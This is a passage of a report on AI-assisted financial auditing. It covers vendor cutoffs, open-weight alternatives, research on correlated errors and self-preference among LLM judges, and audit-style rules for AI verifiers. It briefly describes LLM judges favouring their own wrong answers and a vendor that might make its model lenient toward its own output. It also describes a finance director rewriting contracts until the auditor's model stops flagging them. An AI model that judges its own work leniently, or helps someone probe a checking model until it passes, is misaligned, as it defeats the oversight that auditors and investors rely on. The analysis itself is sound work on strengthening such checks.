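A verifier that uses a different AI vendor from the organization it checks can lose access to that vendor's models. Cursor, a programming tool, lets users choose among models from several vendors. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final date and said Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

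OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that other companies owned by Musk had broken contracts, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Under its agreement with Cursor, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

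OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says access to models has become a means of competition. The stated reason and the commercial one both favored the decision, so the decision does not show which mattered more.

The loss is only partial for Cursor's users. IDC notes that they can keep using supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. They will have to arrange and pay for this separately, and those who accept the models Cursor offers will be using another vendor's.

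OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. An auditor that received the same notice on 1 December would lose the model on 15 February, in the middle of auditing accounts for the year to December. If the auditor had approved only two vendors and its client used the other one, it would have to share the client's vendor, approve a third in a hurry or go back to doing the tests by hand.

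Nothing suggests that a vendor has cut off an auditor, and OpenAI's reasons concerned Cursor's new owner. But audit firms also change hands. Outside investors have been buying into mid-sized firms, and a vendor might object to one of those investors. A firm can reduce the risk by asking for longer notice before a cutoff, or for a promise of access until it finishes any audit it has begun.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

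Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A vendor cannot withdraw a model that an auditor has already downloaded. Running the model in-house also makes security approval much easier, because the client's documents don't have to leave the audit firm.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model in its data, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, slightly above OpenAI's flagship of November 2025 and slightly below the one released in December.

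The gap varies somewhat around the average, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, as of October, and about seven months for a test of interpreting photographs of half-assembled furniture. Neither skill has much to do with accounts, but the furniture test suggests a verifier might notice the difference when checking scanned documents or photographs of stock.

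For much of an audit, a model four or even seven months behind the best seems adequate. Businesses already use less advanced models for much of their work. By September 2026, frontier models made up 45 per cent of the usage that Ramp recorded, down from about 53 per cent in early August, according to Fortune. They still took 69.5 per cent of the spending in October, because they cost more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Models that can do those tasks can presumably also read audit documents such as maintenance contracts.

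The gap between open and closed models matters more if the client uses the newest closed model for its hardest judgements, such as what a loss-making subsidiary is worth. An auditor using an open model would then be checking a stronger model's reasoning with a weaker one. The auditor could use the open model for routine tests and leave the valuation to its own specialists, or to a closed model from a vendor the client had not used for that task.

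Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some audit firms and clients may refuse them for that reason alone, even on computers with no outside connection. In June 2026 only 5.8 per cent of American businesses that buy AI used a model-serving platform, Ramp's rough proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. An auditor that chooses an open-weight model is therefore unlikely to find a typical client using one too. But the companies that do use these models are the heaviest users of AI, so the clients whose accounts depend most on AI are also the most likely to have tried them already.

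## What a shared AI vendor does to a check, and how far the comparison with audit holds

If an auditor and its client use the same vendor's AI, the auditor may repeat the client's mistakes. An update or breakdown at the vendor can also affect both on the same day. The vendor also has an interest in how people judge its product. These problems need different remedies.

### How a shared mistake gets through

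Suppose the medical-equipment distributor's AI gets 5 per cent of its ledger entries wrong, and an independent verifier misses one wrong entry in ten. Then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent of all entries, are wrong and still pass. If the verifier runs on the same model and misses 60 per cent of the wrong entries, the figure is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

In a ledger of 100,000 entries, 5,000 would be wrong. The independent verifier would query 4,500 of these errors, while the verifier with the shared model would query 2,000 and pass the other 3,000. The audit partner sees only the queries, so the ledger would look cleaner under the check that misses more errors.

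### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Moving to another vendor helps only if its model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong options per question, random guessing would have led them to agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for guessing.

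Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference, raising agreement on wrong answers on Helm by about 2 percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared only models from different developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

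Those models are old by now, but the problem has not gone away. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, showed GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The three models were right about 92 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If two models each err 8 per cent of the time, that correlation implies that when one is wrong, the other is wrong too with a probability of

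0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

This is the same as the figure assumed above for a verifier that shares its client's model, even though these three models come from different vendors. The figure is rough because each model made only about 32 errors. The study's confidence interval for the correlation implies a probability between 47 and 71 per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen. By a standard formula, a panel of k judges with an average correlation of r is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

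*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) found that a Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. This is the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to get an independent check by changing vendor.

| Study | Similarity of errors within a family or company | Similarity of errors between them |
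|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* | 0.52 | 0.78 |

*The studies measure similarity differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.*

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. If a question is ambiguous, several models can choose the same reasonable answer and all be marked wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because when Kohli looked only at questions on which at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel of nine was still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

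Small open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07), but they were right only about two thirds of the time. At those rates, a small model would miss about 43 per cent of a leading model's errors, only slightly less than the 48 per cent missed by another company's leading model. It would also wrongly flag a third of the leading model's correct answers, compared with 6 per cent for the other company's model. An audit firm would probably choose a much larger open-weight model, which might be more accurate but also share more errors with the leading models.

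### Models that judge their own work

An auditor and its client can share a vendor but use different models. The auditor might use a newer or larger one, for example, and the studies above mostly compare separate models. A verifier that runs on exactly the same model as the client may also be biased toward accepting reasoning like its own.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage*, using six small open-weight models and questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its answers were correct. On average the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers, with authorship hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer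 were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

If a verifier would accept 10 per cent of another model's wrong entries, those ratios imply that it would accept between 20 and 49 per cent of its own. Between 1.0 and 2.4 per cent of the distributor's entries would then be wrong but accepted, which is less than the illustrative 3 per cent but two to five times the figure for an independent verifier. This range is only a rough indication, because small models reading scans are a poor guide to large ones reading contracts.

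Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models from seven families in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family. The more similar two models' answers were in general, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted. This seems to conflict with the table above, where family made little difference. The models in this experiment were older and open-weight, and they judged finished solutions, which is closer to an auditor's job than answering the same question separately.

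Other studies of whether models favour their own answers have had mixed results. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

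*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model used as a judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8 per cent of this bias, so hiding who made an entry from an auditor's model would not help much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar bias in models that judge descriptions of images, though it was weak in GPT-4o.

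By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that leading models judged models from their own families more leniently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no strong sign of this after subtracting human scores to allow for real differences in quality. Without that correction, a model that prefers its own answer because the answer is better could look biased, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also discusses. The bias probably exists in some models and tasks but not in all. For an audit, whether a model accepts a wrong answer matters more than which of two good answers it prefers.

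### What test questions leave out

An auditor rarely chooses among four options. Suppose the scanner's maintenance contract runs for five years, but the client's model spreads the revenue over three and the auditor's model spreads it over seven. Both are wrong, but because they disagree, someone will look at the contract. On a test with only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so such tests may overstate how many errors would go undetected.

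Tests can also make shared errors look less serious than they are. Researchers choose questions that models often get wrong, whereas most ledger entries are routine. If models err mainly on unusual contracts, their shared errors will fall mostly on entries that may each be worth more than a thousand routine invoices. Shared errors in 3 per cent of entries could affect 1 per cent of revenue or 20 per cent.

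Using a different AI vendor from the one behind the client's ledger gives an auditor little protection against fraud by someone who knows which vendor the auditor uses. Anyone can buy access to the main models, so a finance director who wants to overstate profits can run a misleading contract through the auditor's model, see what it flags and rewrite the contract until it passes.

### Updates, outages and the vendor's interest

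Suppose in October the vendor releases an update that changes how its model reads maintenance contracts. The distributor's ledger and the auditor's tests change at the same time. If the update introduced a mistake, the auditor's software would accept the new entries and might start to flag the old, correct ones. An auditor using another vendor's model would see a sudden change in the client's revenue and ask about it.

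An outage is easier to notice. It may delay the accounts, but it doesn't lead anyone to sign a false report. A second vendor would usually solve the problem, unless both vendors rent servers from the same cloud company. An auditor can guard against updates more cheaply by asking the vendor to keep an old version available and rerunning some of the audit tests on it.

The vendor's interest is closer to an ordinary conflict of interest. If an auditor reports that a client's accounts were wrong because of the vendor's model, the vendor may lose customers. The vendor could in principle make the model more lenient toward its own output, or delay fixing a weakness that has that effect. The auditor would find either hard to detect, and its only power over the vendor is to switch to another one. An audit firm that resells the vendor's products has less reason to switch.

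A rival vendor's model may be biased towards finding fault, since the rival gains when people lose confidence in its competitor. This is less dangerous in a verifier than a bias towards leniency, because a person can review each objection and dismiss the bad ones, but nobody rechecks the entries that the verifier accepted.

### How the same model can still be a useful check

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives the best case for using one model twice. The study used 30 items, a mix of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model that had written the items, identified in the logs as Claude Opus 4.6, did not do significantly worse than GPT-5.4 when it reviewed them in a new session. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7 per cent. But using both models was not significantly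 better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger model rather than a different one.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It has a single author, there are no original records to confirm what the same-model reviews contained, and a program whose accuracy was not checked was used to identify which errors each review had found. A more basic problem for this comparison is that the errors were inserted deliberately, so they were not necessarily ones the model tends to make. A model may be good at finding mistakes planted in its work and still miss mistakes that came from its own misunderstanding.

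Different instructions alone seem to do little to make models' errors more independent. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and asked the models to reason step by step. The nine judges were still worth about two independent ones, and step-by-step reasoning made their errors slightly more alike. Jin and colleagues had models solve a problem again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second attempt produced the same or a compatible error 79 per cent of the time.

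Changing the task worked better. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the model first identifies one visible fact that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival answer. A fresh session then checks the image for that fact without seeing either answer, and the result determines whether the proposed answer is accepted. Compared with the best method of re-solving the problem, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points, using the same model throughout.

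An auditor could similarly ask the model only for the date of the last maintenance visit covered by the scanner contract's price, rather than whether the distributor booked the revenue correctly. If the date is in 2031, a simple rule can flag any entry that puts all the revenue in 2026. The model might still misread the date, but the check no longer relies on it for the accounting judgement that went wrong.

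Some work is also easier to check than to do. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with questions that depended on knowledge, because checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Adding up a ledger is like the mathematics tasks, while valuing a loss-making subsidiary is more like the knowledge questions.

Evidence from outside the client reduces the dependence most. An auditor normally asks a company's bank to confirm the account balance. If the ledger shows £2 million and the bank reports £1.4 million, almost any model can detect the difference, including the one that kept the ledger. The auditor has to obtain the reply directly from the bank. Parmalat, an Italian food company, collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said that a letter confirming an account of almost €4 billion was forged.

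Suppose outside evidence could settle half of the distributor's wrong entries, and the verifier missed 10 per cent of those but still missed 60 per cent of the rest. It would miss 35 per cent of the wrong entries overall, so 1.75 per cent of all entries would be wrong but pass the check.

| Verifier | Wrong entries it misses | All entries that pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.5% |
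| Same model, with outside evidence for half the errors | 35% | 1.75% |
| Another vendor's leading model | 48% | 2.4% |
| Same model, no outside evidence | 60% | 3% |

*The 48 per cent comes from the average correlation between leading models of different vendors in Hossain and colleagues' test. The other rates are assumptions.*

On these numbers, the auditor gains more by writing to banks and customers than by switching AI vendors, and it can do both. But a bank can confirm only how much money is in an account. The hospital can confirm that it paid for the scanner and five years of maintenance, but someone still has to decide how much of the payment counts as this year's revenue.

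### What carries over from audit

| Point of comparison | Company audits | Checks that rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Four firms audit nearly all large companies | A few vendors sell the leading models |
| Exclusion by earlier ties | A firm that advises the client may be ineligible | A vendor that the client uses is a poor choice for the same task |
| Loss of a supplier | The other three firms could not easily absorb its clients | Clients and auditors could lose the same tool at once |
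| Main danger | The auditor has a reason to be lenient | The verifier makes the same error without any motive |
| Effect of banning other business | Removes one reason to be lenient | Leaves the model's errors unchanged |
| Time needed to change | Months or years | Possibly days, for a vendor the firm has already approved |
| Visibility | Companies publish their auditor's name and fees | The model may be hidden inside other software |

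Working for a client disqualifies a model from fewer checks than it does an audit firm. Tax advice to one subsidiary can rule out a whole firm as the group's auditor, but a model that keeps the client's sales ledger can still check its payroll if another model prepared the payroll. A model is also quicker to replace than an audit team, since a new one can read the same 1,000 contracts in an afternoon. The firm would still need to test the new model before relying on it.

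The comparison with audit holds better for dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace. Regulators find it hard to ban a Big Four firm because its clients would have no other auditor to turn to. If a regulator discovered in January that a leading model misread a common type of contract, it would face a similar problem. Barring the model from audits could delay the accounts of hundreds of companies, while allowing it would mean accepting checks with a known weakness. Auditors could switch models more easily than a banned firm's clients could switch auditors, but if they all chose the same alternative, its vendor might not have enough computing capacity.

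The largest difference is that audit rules try to change auditors' incentives, while a model's errors don't depend on who pays for it. A ban on selling tax advice to audit clients works, when it does, because an auditor with less to lose is more willing to object. But if a client's model misreads a contract and the auditor's software makes the same mistake, even an auditor chosen at random and paid from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, would pass the resulting entry.

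Joint audits and rotation might not help either, if both firms test contracts with the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a model it had picked at random. If 20 employers had unrelated preferences, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but when the employers used the models, about 20 per cent got none. In auditing, the risk is repeated acceptance rather than repeated rejection, since a mistake in a company's accounts that one auditor's model accepts may also be accepted by the next one's.

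Shared mistakes also matter to investors who own shares in many companies. If each auditor makes its own mistakes, some companies' reported profits will be too high and others' too low, so the errors partly cancel out. They don't cancel out if the auditors' models share one mistake about revenue, because the errors all go the same way.

### Which audit rules could be adapted

Researchers recommend several precautions when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues want evaluators to report how similar the models are and correct for it. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of cases with known answers to find mistakes that judges share. Kohli would treat a panel of judges with caution if it is worth less than half its nominal size. Lu and colleagues advise choosing a verifier that reasons differently from the model it checks. These recommendations concern AI evaluation in general,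 and the rules for auditors below are inferred from them and from existing audit law.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and it already covers auditors' fees. The auditor could tell the audit committee which vendor's model and version it used for each important test, and the client could do the same for the models it uses on its ledger. The committee would then know where the two overlap. Publishing the auditor's list would help investors, but a dishonest finance director could also learn from it which model to practise deceiving, so it may be better to give the details only to the committee and the regulator.

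A second rule could require auditors to use at least two vendors for the riskiest entries. This resembles a joint audit but costs far less, because the second model does not need its own partners and staff. Two judges with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding a third raises that only to 1.7. Requiring two vendors therefore seems reasonable, but requiring five would mostly give people more objections to read.

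Regulators could also bar an auditor from using the client's vendor, just as they bar it from selling the client certain services. A bar on the whole audit could worsen the shortage of auditors. In the earlier example of three firms, the chance that fewer than two can bid would rise from 21.6 to 51.5 per cent if each firm also had a 0.3 probability of depending on the client's vendor and could not switch. Applying the bar to each task separately would exclude hardly any firms, provided firms had approved a second vendor.

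But a bar based on the vendor's name might not achieve much, because a company could obey it and still end up with nearly the same model twice. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Measuring the overlap directly would be better. Accountants could redo a random sample of a client's entries by hand, as technicians repeated a share of the pollution readings in Gujarat, and count how many of the real errors the auditor's model had missed. At an error rate of 5 per cent, they would need to redo about 1,000 entries to find 50 errors. An independent verifier would miss about five of these, while one with a 60 per cent miss rate would miss about 30, so even a sample of this size would reveal a badly dependent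 check.

Telling a miss rate of 60 per cent from one of 48 per cent is much harder. It would take roughly 270 errors for each model, or about 5,400 entries, more than most single audits could justify. A regulator could pool results from many clients and test the main models whenever a vendor released a new version. Otherwise, each audit firm would have to do this alone, and a small firm probably could not afford to.
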